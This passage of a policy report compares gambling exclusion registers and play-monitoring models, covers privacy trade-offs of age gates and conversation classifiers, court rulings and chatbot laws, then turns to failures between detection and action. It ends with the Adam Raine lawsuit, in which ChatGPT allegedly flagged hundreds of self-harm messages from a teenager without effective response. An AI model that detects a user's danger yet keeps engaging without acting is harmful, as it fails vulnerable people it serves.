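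People who can't or won't recognise their gambling problem need someone else to act. German law requires gambling companies to exclude customers when there is reason to think that they are at risk of addiction, too deep in debt or staking more than they can afford. Relatives can also request an exclusion, and the customer can respond to the request. An imposed exclusion lasts until an authority agrees to lift it.

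Companies and relatives seldom use their power to have someone excluded. Meyer counts 303,876 exclusions in 2024, of which 3.2% were imposed and the rest were voluntary. The imposed share was 11.1% in casinos but 1.1%, or 461 exclusions, among companies offering online slot machines, which also have to run automated systems to detect early signs of addiction.

Meyer suspects that gambling companies have a conflict of interest. In one study, people with gambling problems accounted for about 60% of German casinos' turnover, so a company that excludes them loses some of its best customers. Companies may also prefer to persuade customers to exclude themselves, which the register would record as voluntary. The register doesn't show how often this happens, or how many imposed exclusions came from relatives.

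The register still misses most people with a gambling disorder. Germany has about 1.38 million of them, so the register would cover only 22% even if every exclusion belonged to a different person with the disorder. Preliminary evidence suggests that imposed exclusion works about as well as voluntary exclusion, with similar rates of abstinence. That matters for age gates, which are nearly always imposed. But companies and relatives choose whom to exclude, rather than assigning people at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the results.

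### How companies recognise harmful play

With monitoring, the company looks at every customer's records and tries to pick out those in trouble, whether or not anyone has asked for help.

*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a fairly simple system that five large British gambling companies helped to develop. It has nine markers, including more frequent deposits, failed deposits and late-night play. Each marker scores from 0 to 3, and the company steps in when the total reaches 8. Late-night play alone scores at most 3, so it can't trigger a response, but a customer who also deposits more often and has payments declined could reach the threshold.

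Some of the measures track change, such as a deposit 2.5 times a customer's six-month average, and others track level, such as 20 deposits in 28 days. Measures of change help with customers of very different means because they compare people with their own past. A student who suddenly doubles a small stake might stand out, while a rich woman who has always staked large sums won't.

Chasing losses, or gambling more to win back lost money, is an important sign of addiction. Records don't show players' motives, so researchers use patterns of behaviour as a substitute. Some count three or more deposits within 12 hours, or a deposit less than an hour after a bet. Auer and Griffiths also measured how often players kept gambling until their account was nearly empty.

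Researchers need examples of people with and without a gambling problem to train a model. Auer and Griffiths used 945 customers of a European online casino who had taken a nine-question problem gambling test on its website. They matched each person's answers to their play over the previous 30 days, trained the model on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest.

The problem gamblers lost an average of €68 on each day they gambled, while the others were slightly ahead. The problem gamblers also made more deposits per session, 1.41 compared with 1.04. But they deposited less in total over the month, €432 compared with €631, so a rule based only on monthly deposits would have ranked them as the safer group. Their total was probably lower because many had taken breaks.

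The better of the two models had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.729, which means it had a 72.9% chance of giving a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen person without a problem. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Auer and Griffiths overstate this result by calling it "high accuracy". If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of people without a problem would find only about 34% of problem gamblers.

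Precision would depend on the base rate, as it does for a distress classifier. In this sample, 26% of people were problem gamblers, so about 54% of the flags would be correct. If 3% of a company's customers were problem gamblers, the share would fall to 9%. The base rate among ordinary customers is probably far lower than in the sample, because the players in the sample had gone to the responsible gambling page and chosen to take the test. By contrast, in a study that applied the nine markers to a betting site, fewer than 1% of players scored high enough for a response on an average day.

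### The trouble with learning from people who self-exclude

Few customers fill in questionnaires, so many researchers train models to predict self-exclusion, which every company already records. Hopfgartner and colleagues did this with 25,720 customers in six countries, using their play in November and December 2020 to predict who would self-exclude in January. Of these customers, 414 (1.6%) did.

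People were more likely to exclude themselves if they made more deposits per session, used more payment methods, played more types of game, had recently changed their spending limits or had excluded themselves before. In five of the six countries, the amounts people staked, lost or deposited did not improve the model's predictions once it included these habits, which is useful for a company whose customers have very different incomes.

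But the model predicts who will ask for a break, and many of those people may have no gambling problem. In another study that Auer and Griffiths cite, just over half of the players who closed their accounts for six months did so within a week of opening them. Some may have been protecting themselves from an old addiction, and others may just have lost interest. The training data also counts a man who gambles away his wages every month but never self-excludes as a healthy customer, so if the model flags him, the researchers record a false positive.

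Measuring a model against self-exclusion can make it look much better than it is. Suppose that 38% of problem gamblers eventually self-exclude, as in the Swedish survey, and that a model finds 80% of them but only 30% of the rest. Its recall is 80% when measured against self-exclusion, but 49% for all problem gamblers. The people it misses are mostly those who won't seek help by themselves, for whom monitoring is most useful.

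Hopfgartner and colleagues acknowledge that this label is disputed. They propose using their findings to tell high-risk customers about self-exclusion early. A model that finds likely self-excluders suits that purpose quite well, but it is a poor basis for deciding who has an addiction.

Questionnaires are a better label, but Auer and Griffiths' model, which used them, still owed part of its accuracy to people who had already tried to stop. Recent breaks from gambling were among its most important signals, and 46% of the problem gamblers had taken one, compared with 12% of the others. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that studies in this field test their models against proxies for harm rather than clinical diagnoses.

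### What calls, letters and limits achieve

The best trial of a response to heavy gambling involved customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. In *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) took people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most money in a year, without using a model to choose them. They formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex with similar ages and losses, then randomly assigned one person in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

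The callers had trained in motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change. They asked customers to guess how much they had lost over the year and offered to tell them the real figure. If a customer wanted to cut down, the caller helped them set a limit or arrange a break. Calls lasted six minutes on average, according to the team's second paper on the trial, *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (2020).

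The researchers measured theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share that the company keeps on average, to remove the effect of luck in individual wins. Over the next 12 months, theoretical loss fell by 30% among people who got a call, 13% among those who got a letter and 7% among those who were not contacted. Heavy gamblers often cut back without any contact, as the last group did, so a before-and-after study without a control group would have overstated the call's effect.

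The 30% fall applies only to groups in which the call and the letter both got through. The company reached 633 of the 1,003 people it meant to phone, and those who pick up may be more ready to change. If the people it couldn't reach behaved like those who weren't contacted, the fall across everyone assigned a call would be a little over 21%. The fall was also larger with a call than with no contact when the researchers counted everyone as assigned, which is the fairer test.

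More than 93% of participants were still customers a year later, so the contact didn't drive many people away. But the records don't cover other companies' sites, so some customers may have spent less with Norsk Tipping and more elsewhere.

In Sweden, the state-owned company Svenska Spel phoned customers who had lost more than about €9,000 in a year, or whose self-test showed a high risk. For people under 25, a loss of about €900 in a month was enough. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 people who took the call with 1,504 who never answered. Over the next four weeks, 10% of those who took the call set or lowered a limit, against 5% of those who never answered, and 11% self-excluded, against 8%. Those who took the call also had lower theoretical losses, but they weren't clearly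 more likely to stop gambling altogether.

This is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial because whether someone answered the phone was not decided at random. The study also left out 241 people who answered but refused to talk, and they may have been the least willing to change. Some of its authors work for the company.

Other trials suggest that a typical message does much less than the Norwegian call. Smith, Free and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized feedback interventions for indicated prevention of gambling disorder*, combined 18 trials in which people received feedback on their own gambling. At follow-up, the average benefit was 0.1 standard deviations, which means about 54% of people who got feedback would do better than the average person who didn't. The effect was larger with a therapist (0.18) than without one (0.03).

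Human contact may not always be necessary. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, a study of Dutch online gamblers, found that people spent less time and money after either an email or a call, and that emails seemed to work as well as calls. If so, companies could contact far more people. But the randomised evidence favours a conversation, and a company with a million customers could call the 5,000 who lose the most with only about 500 hours on the phone.

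A limit imposed by one company is harder to ignore than a call, but it doesn't stop people from gambling at other companies. Håkansson and Åkesson cite a Swedish survey of people whom a company had shut out after they reached its maximum loss. Those with gambling problems commonly then gambled elsewhere. A limit across all companies would need a shared record of everyone's losses, which would reveal far more than a list of people who have asked to be barred.

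### Britain's financial risk checks

Britain is about to add a check that uses a customer's behaviour to decide when to look up facts about them. When a customer deposits an unusually large amount, the gambling company will ask a credit reference agency whether that customer is in financial difficulty. Companies already have to do a lighter check for public signs of money trouble at a much lower threshold. The Gambling Commission set that threshold at net deposits of £150 in 30 days from February 2025.

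The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (July 2026) announced that only the largest companies will carry out the new checks at first, mostly on customers who deposit more than £5,000 net of withdrawals in 24 hours. The final limits will be £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, and £750 or £2,000 over the same periods for people under 25. The lower limits for younger adults use age as a rough guide to risk, much as a chatbot might set a lower threshold for teenagers.

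The check will give the company an overall rating and four facts about defaults, arrears and debt plans, but it won't block anyone. The company then decides what to do, such as sending less advertising or helping the customer set a limit.

Most gamblers will never notice the checks. The Commission expects to check fewer than 3% of accounts. In its pilot, agencies could assess 97% of those customers without asking them for documents, compared with the 80% the government had predicted. Fewer than one account in 1,000 would therefore need a check involving the customer, for example because they had recently moved to Britain.

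The 97% reflects how easily the agencies could produce an answer, not how often the answer was right. Even a correct answer is about debt, which isn't the same as gambling harm. Someone can fall behind on a mortgage after an illness and still gamble within his means, while another person can gamble away an inheritance and keep a perfect credit record. The Commission does have evidence that high-spending gamblers are worth checking, since they are two to five times as likely as other consumers to have defaulted on a debt in the past year.

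Critics in the industry object that credit agencies give different answers about the same person. Evans (2026), in *Data inconsistences and 'self-harm on an immense scale'*, reports that companies, lawyers and politicians all raised this objection, and that the opposition's gambling spokesman urged the government to take control of the regulator. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, replies for the Commission that when agencies disagree, it is most likely because one has missed a problem or not yet recorded it. If so, most of the errors would be false negatives, and the same customer could get help from one company but not from another.

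Gamblers object to the intrusion, and some ask why betting needs a financial check when buying a car doesn't. Companies warn that checks will push big spenders to illegal sites. Rhodes answers that many companies already demand bank statements, and that a check customers don't notice should drive fewer of them away. The government has accepted that requests for bank documents have a "chilling effect", as the minister Murray (2026) said in *Gambling*. Rhodes' argument is plausible about the check itself. But the customers the policy is for, who lose their bonuses or get a lower limit because of the check, will certainly notice those changes.

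The evidence behind the decision is also disputed. Parliament's Culture, Media and Sport Committee has asked the Commission to publish its full data and methods, according to a summary of the committee's *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Gardner* (2026). BettingJobs' *A shambles* reports that an adviser resigned because the checks would begin before any independent evaluation.

The first stage may not settle much, because companies could find many people in difficulty and do little for them. The Commission has said that it won't punish companies early on for failing to act after a check. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission named the groups that will work out the details and promised a timetable for the end of the year.

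### Registers and monitoring compared

| | Exclusion register | Monitoring of play |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Mostly people who ask; 38% of problem gamblers in the Swedish survey had used one | Every customer of a licensed company, though models miss many problem gamblers |
| Effect | Large reported benefits, without a control group | In Norway, a 30% fall in theoretical loss after a call, against 7% with no contact |
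| Evasion | Unlicensed sites, other people's accounts, games outside the register | Unlicensed sites, or spreading play across several companies |

Monitoring has the better evidence, mainly because a company can easily assign some customers to get a call and others to get none, while it would be hard to justify refusing self-exclusion to half of those who ask for it. The stronger trial doesn't mean that a call does more good than a register, since someone who wants to stop completely and stays off illegal sites for five years gains far more than they would from a 30% cut.

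Registers and calls also suit different people. In the British survey, 76% of users wanted to stop gambling online or altogether, which is what a register offers. A call suits someone who hasn't yet decided that they have a problem. It can also lead them to join a register, as it did for some of Svenska Spel's customers, so part of the benefit of monitoring may come from the registers people then join.

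Neither exclusion registers nor monitoring of play covers unlicensed sites. Evasion through these sites is a more serious problem for registers, because a person who meant to give up gambling may end up with a company that offers no protection.

### What carries over to chatbots

The biggest difference from chatbots is that a gambling company can measure a customer's losses exactly for a year after a phone call. A chatbot company has a record of what a user wrote, but the harm it most wants to prevent happens outside the chat, and a user who stops mentioning suicide may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Even in gambling, a loss is only a rough measure of harm, since the same sum can ruin one person and barely affect another.

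People who self-exclude want the gate, at least on the day they sign up, while a 15-year-old in a teen mode usually didn't ask for it. If about 30% of Swedish self-excluders still reached an online casino, we might expect more evasion from teenagers who never agreed to any restriction. But the self-excluders were often fighting an addiction, and most teenagers have no such compulsion to reach the adult version of a chatbot. The Swedish figure is therefore better evidence that evasion is a risk than of how many teenagers would do it.

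Voluntary gates could work for some adult chatbot users. A man who knows that he becomes absorbed in romantic roleplay when he is lonely could block it for six months, with no way to cancel if he felt lonely again. ChatGPT already lets users choose a trusted contact in advance, though they can remove the contact at any time. But a user who blocked roleplay on one chatbot could still turn to another, just as gamblers excluded from one casino could go to others before national registers existed.

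Chatbot companies face almost the same label problem. They can easily see who clicked on a helpline banner or said that they wanted help, but a classifier trained on those users would learn to find people who reach out and could miss those who hide their distress. To avoid this, a company needs clinicians to read a random sample of conversations, including ones that nobody flagged, as they did for Ash.

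The Norwegian trial is probably the most useful model for chatbot companies. Its selection rule was crude, its callers were well trained, and it had a control group against which to measure the effect of their calls. A company could test its responses to distress the same way, by giving everyone basic crisis help and randomly offering some people a conversation with a trained person as well.

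## Privacy costs and the burden on people who are not at risk

Most gamblers don't have to provide documents for Britain's financial risk checks, but the checks still reveal information about people's debts to betting companies. Gates and classifiers on other services also reduce privacy, and most of the people affected are not at risk.

### What each design has to know

The 40-year-old man from the earlier example might have to submit a selfie or a passport once to pass an account-level gate, which then doesn't require access to anything he writes. A classifier doesn't require his name or age, but it processes his messages for as long as he uses the service.

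Identity data and conversation logs do different damage if they leak. A thief could use a scan of a user's passport to open accounts in the user's name. The user can replace the passport but not their face, and if their employer reads a conversation they had about suicide, they can't undo the disclosure.

Some companies learn more from a classifier than others do. A chatbot company must process users' messages to answer them, so a classifier on the same computers collects no new text. But it does create a new record, a label marking a user as a possible suicide risk. The company can store that label and show it to staff, and a court can demand it. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption can't read messages, because only the users' devices hold the keys. To run a classifier on its servers, it would have to give up that protection for everybody.

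Age prediction is an account-level gate, but it monitors users continuously, as a conversation classifier does. An adult ChatGPT user can end the age-prediction monitoring by passing a selfie check. Some people would gladly do so, while others would rather be profiled than submit a photo.

### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into a customer support contractor's systems and might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. Discord had more than 200 million monthly users, so this was about one user in 2,900.

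The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Discord had said that its ordinary face scan ran on the user's own phone and sent no biometric data to anyone. The documents were exposed through the backup process for people who disputed the scan's result. Many of them were presumably adults who had submitted their documents because the gate had wrongly restricted them.

A promise to delete documents helps only if the company keeps it. Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, admitted only women and asked applicants for a selfie or identity document. In July 2025, it disclosed a breach of about 13,000 of these images, although it had promised in its privacy policy to delete them immediately after verifying the applicant.

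### Adults who have to prove their age

An adult whom a gate mistakes for a child can accept the restrictions, prove their age or leave. The number of adults who face this choice depends heavily on whether the service checks everyone or only the people it suspects are children. If a check takes three minutes, checking all 900,000 adults in the earlier million-user example would take 45,000 hours, while checking only the 45,000 who were wrongly restricted would take 2,250 hours. Age prediction therefore spares most adults the check, but it requires the service to profile all of them.

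Some adults can't prove their age with a document. A 2021 survey for the British government, done before voters had to show photo identification, found that about 2% of people had no suitable document and about 4% had none in which they were still recognisable. A selfie check helps many of them, but someone who is 19, looks 16 and has no passport may be unable to leave a teen mode.

It is hard to tell how many people give up at an age check. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has said its traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80% after it began checking visitors' ages there in 2023. Aylo campaigns against laws that require such checks, and its figure, like the other traffic data on pornography sites, doesn't show who stopped visiting. The figure also concerns material that people have unusual reasons to keep private.

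When an age check makes people leave a chatbot, who leaves matters more than how many, because a man who gives up at the check while feeling suicidal also misses the helpline information the chatbot could have given him.

### What scanning exposes

A fully automatic classifier can be fairly discreet. When Claude shows a crisis banner, for example, no relative or helpline sees the conversation. Having a person read the flagged messages is more intrusive. If staff reviewed every flag in the million-user example, they would read the messages of nearly 10,000 people a week who were not in crisis. Human review protects these people from a needless call to their family, but it also lets a stranger read some of the most personal things they have written.

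Flagged material can also leak. The press investigation of school monitoring mentioned earlier began partly with such a leak. When a school district in Vancouver, Washington, answered a request for records about its Gaggle software, it gave reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents without removing names. The documents included writing about depression, suicide and bullying. Because a classifier had gathered the students' most sensitive work in one place, the leak was much worse than a leak of randomly chosen homework would have been.

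A disclosure can do harm even when nobody has hacked the system. Reporters found at least six students whose writing about their sexuality or gender had reached school officials because monitoring software flagged it. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. That figure overstates how common outing is, because a whole class may know the same student, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to one district.

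Companies can design a detector to notify fewer people. In 2021, Apple announced a feature that would detect nude images in children's messages, warn the child and, for those under 13, notify a parent if the child viewed or sent the image anyway. Critics objected that the notice could out gay children or endanger those with violent parents. Apple kept the warning, which runs on the child's device, and dropped the automatic notice. The change protects children whom the notice could have harmed, but children in trouble now have to ask for help themselves, and those who don't ask are left without it.

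As a compromise, OpenAI's alerts tell parents the type of concern but don't include a transcript. But a frightened parent will probably ask what their child wrote, and the child may find it hard to refuse. Calls to the police expose people further, because officers can come to their home and a hospital may detain them for assessment.

### Whether monitoring deters people from asking for help

If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will say less. The best evidence comes from research on doctors and therapists, who have faced the same problem for much longer.

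In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Ford, Millstein and colleagues randomly assigned 562 Californian high school students to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third.

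| What the doctor promised | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Nothing | 53% |

When the doctor admitted to exceptions, about one in seven of the students who would otherwise have come back no longer would. But explaining the exceptions worked better than saying nothing. For a chatbot, this favours telling teenagers in advance when a parent might get an alert, which could reassure those who think their parents see everything. The students were imagining a visit, though, and someone in real distress may behave differently.

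Therapy clients who have concealed suicidal thoughts describe a similar fear. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"* (Blanchard and Farber, 2020), 70% of 66 such clients said they had worried about practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalised against their will. In a 2021 survey of students, again by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% said they didn't share their true thoughts online because of monitoring. Some of what those students held back was probably cruel or reckless, so not all of this self-censorship is harmful.

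None of this research involved chatbots, and people often tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a doctor. Still, a hypothetical example shows how much deterrence would cancel out the benefit of alerts. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers at risk would confide in a chatbot, that its reply alone would help 100 of them, and that alerts to parents would help another 60. The alerts would do more good than harm unless over 37% of the teenagers stopped confiding. If the alerts helped only 20 more, that limit would fall to 17%, not far above the one in seven whom the doctor lost.

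That calculation assumes alerts never make things worse at home. It also treats all teenagers alike, when those with the most to fear from their parents are probably the first to stop mentioning suicide. A company could measure the effect by comparing how often teenagers mention suicide in the weeks before and after they link their accounts to a parent's, although a fall could also mean they felt better.

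### Proving an age without giving a name

Cryptography can remove much of the privacy cost of a gate. The most ambitious attempt is an age verification app whose prototype appeared in July 2025 together with the European Commission's *Commission presents guidelines and age verification app prototype* (2025). In outline, it works like this:

1. The user installs the app and proves her age once to an issuer, such as a government agency or a bank, for example with an electronic identity card.
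2. The issuer sends her phone a batch of digital certificates. Each one states that the holder is over 18, without a name or birth date, and carries the issuer's digital signature.
3. When she opens a restricted website, the site asks for proof of age, and she approves the request in the app.
4. The app sends one certificate. The phone also proves that it holds a secret key tied to that certificate, so a copied certificate is useless on another phone.
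5. The site checks the signature against a list of trusted issuers and lets her in. The app doesn't use that certificate again.

According to the European Commission, users keep control of their identity and exact age, and nobody can track which content they look at. How far this is true depends on which parties share information with each other.

| Who is looking | What they can learn |
|---|---|
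| The issuer | Her identity, and that she wanted proof of age, but not which sites she visits |
| The website | That the phone's holder has a valid proof, along with her internet address and anything in her account |
| Two websites together | Nothing from the certificates, since each site received a different one |
| The issuer and a website together | Potentially her identity, by matching the signature on the certificate |

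A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical method that lets a phone prove to a website that it holds a validly signed certificate without showing the certificate or the signature. The issuer and the website then have nothing to match, even if a court orders both to hand over their records. The website can still recognise a user who logs in under her own name.

Better privacy makes it easier to use the app on someone else's behalf. If a 19-year-old approves requests for his younger sister and ten of her friends, the websites receive eleven valid proofs that appear unrelated. Detecting that they all came from one person would require linking the accounts, which the design prevents. Issuers can limit the number of certificates, but he needs only one for each person.

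The app also doesn't help anyone who lacks a suitable phone or a document that an issuer accepts. It moves some of the risk to the issuers, who still see identity documents. In April 2026, the European Commission said it would publish a list of providers that meet its privacy and security standards, and called for independent scrutiny of cybersecurity.

Agence Europe's *European Commission advocates consistent European approach to age verification* reports that the Commission wanted every member state to have a working age verification solution by 31 December 2026. The Commission's app uses the same technical specifications as the digital identity wallets that European governments are introducing, according to *European Commission presented guidelines and age verification app prototype*, a notice from Bulgaria's communications regulator, CRC. If people already have a wallet for other purposes,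 proving their age will take little extra effort.

### Checks on the device, short retention and later requests

When a model on the user's own phone estimates their age, the photo stays on the phone and the service receives only the result, such as "over 18". The service has to trust software on a device that the user controls. A determined teenager could feed the software a recorded video instead of the camera's picture, and the service would have no image to examine later. If the estimate is wrong, users who appeal may have to send the documents that the design was meant to avoid, as Discord's users found.

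Keeping documents for a short time limits how much a thief can take at once. If a company checks 1,000 documents a day and deletes each after seven days, it holds about 7,000 at any moment. If it kept them for a year, it would hold 365,000. But even with seven-day deletion, an attacker who stays undetected for a year can copy nearly all 365,000 as they arrive.

Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, the judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That general duty ended in September, but for several months people who had deleted a conversation about their health could not be sure it was gone. A company can't be made to hand over data it never collected, which is the main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs and on-device checks over quick deletion.

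A service can also ask for proof of age only when someone requests something risky, as YouTube does in Europe. If 5% of a million users ever make such a request, the other 950,000 never have to prove their age. For the 50,000 who do, the record of the check can reveal what they requested, but an anonymous proof separates that request from their identity.

Privacy safeguards help gates more than classifiers. A certificate can show that a woman is over 18 without revealing anything else about her, but no certificate can show that she isn't in crisis tonight. To assess that, a classifier has to read what she wrote. The company can limit who learns the result by running the classifier automatically, deleting the score within hours and asking her before telling anyone, but a machine will still have examined her conversation.

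### How courts have weighed the burden on adults

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, the United States Supreme Court considered a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law also forbids the websites, and the companies that run the checks, from keeping identifying information.

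The main question in the case was how strictly judges should examine the law. The appeals court had asked only whether it was reasonable. The website operators wanted strict scrutiny, under which a law that restricts speech must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court chose a test between the two. Justice Thomas wrote that adults have a right to see this material but no right to avoid proving their age first, so the burden on their speech was incidental. The court upheld the law because it served an important interest and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

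Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that protecting children was a compelling aim and that the law might survive strict scrutiny. But she thought Texas should have to show that no less burdensome method would work as well. She also rejected the comparison with showing ID at the door of a club, because a website visitor hands over information that somebody could record and link to what they watch. This argument is strongest when the proof of age reveals the visitor's name, and weakest for a system like the European app, which doesn't.

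The ruling doesn't settle whether age checks for social media or chatbots are constitutional. Children have no constitutional right to the material that the Texas law covers, but they do have a right to read and discuss most other things. In August 2025, the court let Mississippi enforce an age verification law for social media while a challenge continued. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with that step but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

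France's constitutional court was much more concerned about checks on everyone. Parliament had voted on 21 July 2026 to bar under-15s from social media, starting with new accounts on 1 September and extending to existing ones in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), published on 14 August, struck down the ban before it took effect.

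The court accepted the aim of protecting children from addiction, isolation, harassment, pornography and fraud. It objected mainly that the ban didn't distinguish among services or among children. The ban applied to any platform where people could connect, share content and discover other users, whatever its features or dangers. Online encyclopaedias and a few educational services were exempt, but sites where people share information and help one another were not. Parents could not allow a particular service, and the law took no account of a child's maturity or family situation.

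The Conseil constitutionnel then reasoned that excluding under-15s requires everyone, including adults, to prove their age, and that the law hadn't set out the conditions and limits for doing so. It concluded that Parliament had failed to provide the legal safeguards that the right to privacy requires.

This part of the ruling doesn't forbid age checks. A new law could require anonymous proof of age, ban the storage of documents and still exclude children, if it also answered the objections about scope. President Macron asked the prime minister for a legally stronger text that would comply with European law (罗, 2026, *法国宪法委员会否决15岁以下社媒禁令*).

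The French and American judges disagree less than their results suggest, partly because the laws differed. The Texas law covers a narrow kind of website and bans keeping identifying data, while the French law covered most social platforms and didn't specify how users would prove their age. But the French court treated proof of age as a privacy matter that the legislature itself had to regulate, and the American majority treated it mainly as a minor obstacle to speech.

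### Laws that require gates, classifiers or both

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes duties of both kinds on companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. For users of all ages, the operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. In practice, the operator needs some way to detect such thoughts.

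The operator has other duties only toward users it knows are minors. It must tell them that they are talking to a machine, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. The law doesn't require age checks, so adults don't have to identify themselves. But a company that avoids finding out its users' ages may have fewer duties than one that checks.

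A separate California law, AB 1043, narrows that loophole. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operating systems, starting in January 2027, to ask for the user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps that request it. An app developer who receives the bracket counts as knowing the user's age range. The law doesn't require a document to prove age, so the burden on adults is small, but a child who sets up her own phone can lie about her age.

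SB 243 requires operators to report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, but the reports cannot include personal information about users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, which gives companies a reason to refer too many people rather than too few. Unnecessary referrals are mostly harmless when the user just sees a helpline message.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues against copying age verification from social media laws. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes money from technology companies, which would have to pay for age checks. But her preference for targeted safeguards fits the evidence that a crisis response is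 useful at every age.

The European Union is considering much heavier use of gates. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on risky social networks and video platforms. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). In November 2025, Parliament called for a minimum age of 16, or 13 with parental consent, and insisted that age checks be accurate and protect children's privacy (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

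According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, an analysis for a German media research institute, platforms would have six months to find out which account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they couldn't establish. An adult who ignored the request could therefore lose years of photos and contacts, which is harsher than being put in ChatGPT's teen mode.

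A platform could skip the check if it was highly certain that the account holder was over 15, for example because of a stored credit card or the account's opening date. Nobody who is under 15 today can have opened an account in 2010. This exemption could spare a large share of adults the check, using information the platform already has. New users and people with recent accounts would bear most of the burden.

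The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors but doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to work out who is a minor, and the European Commission repeats this in its guidelines on the law. The proposal would reverse that principle by in effect making such processing compulsory wherever a platform is unsure whether a user is a minor.

Parents would have to identify themselves too. They could open a restricted account for a 13- or 14-year-old, with an hour's use a day and control over new contacts, but they may first have to prove that they have custody. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Germany is among the countries with doubts about that requirement. A birth certificate may not show who has custody after a divorce, and a child in foster care may have several adults with different powers. In *Vier unbequeme Fragen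 an den Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026), the technology researcher Michael Veale warns that the act could endanger children in difficult families and force even harmless services to check ages.

Meineck (2026) reported in November, in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*, that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU's institutions on privacy, considers the planned age checks neither necessary nor mature enough. Schmon (2026), writing for EFF in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, similarly argues that the checks would undermine every user's privacy. The Commission can answer that its own app reveals only whether someone is old enough. That is a good answer for people who can use the app, but a much weaker one for those who have to provide a selfie or a scanned passport instead.

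According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, the proposal would require companies to avoid chatbot features that simulate personal relationships in ways likely to make children emotionally dependent. The duty covers general chatbots as well as companions, and Dreyer notes that the draft makes its design rules the default for all users. These chatbot rules rely on neither an age limit nor a detector, so companies can apply them without checking passports or reading messages. But they also restrict adults who want an affectionate chatbot, and a company that lets them switch the restriction off will need some way to tell that they are adults.

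## What individual cases show about failures between detection and action

A service that identifies a vulnerable user and detects that they are in danger must still act usefully. Individual cases are the best evidence of whether it does, because they can show one person's messages, the flags those messages triggered and what the company did next. A safeguard can fail at four steps: identification (working out what kind of user this is), detection (noticing the danger), escalation (getting the warning to someone who can act on it) and response (what the service then says or does).

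Individual cases can't show how often each step fails. People don't sue when a chatbot steers them to a helpline in time, and many deaths never become cases because no relative looks at the chats. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI, but that count is almost no help in judging how well ChatGPT serves the far larger number of people who tell it about suicidal thoughts.

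Most of the details below come from complaints. These are one side's allegations, and lawyers chose the excerpts.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages per week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April.

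If these figures are right, the choice of threshold hardly mattered. Even a company that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to act, and counting flags per account would have shown the trend.

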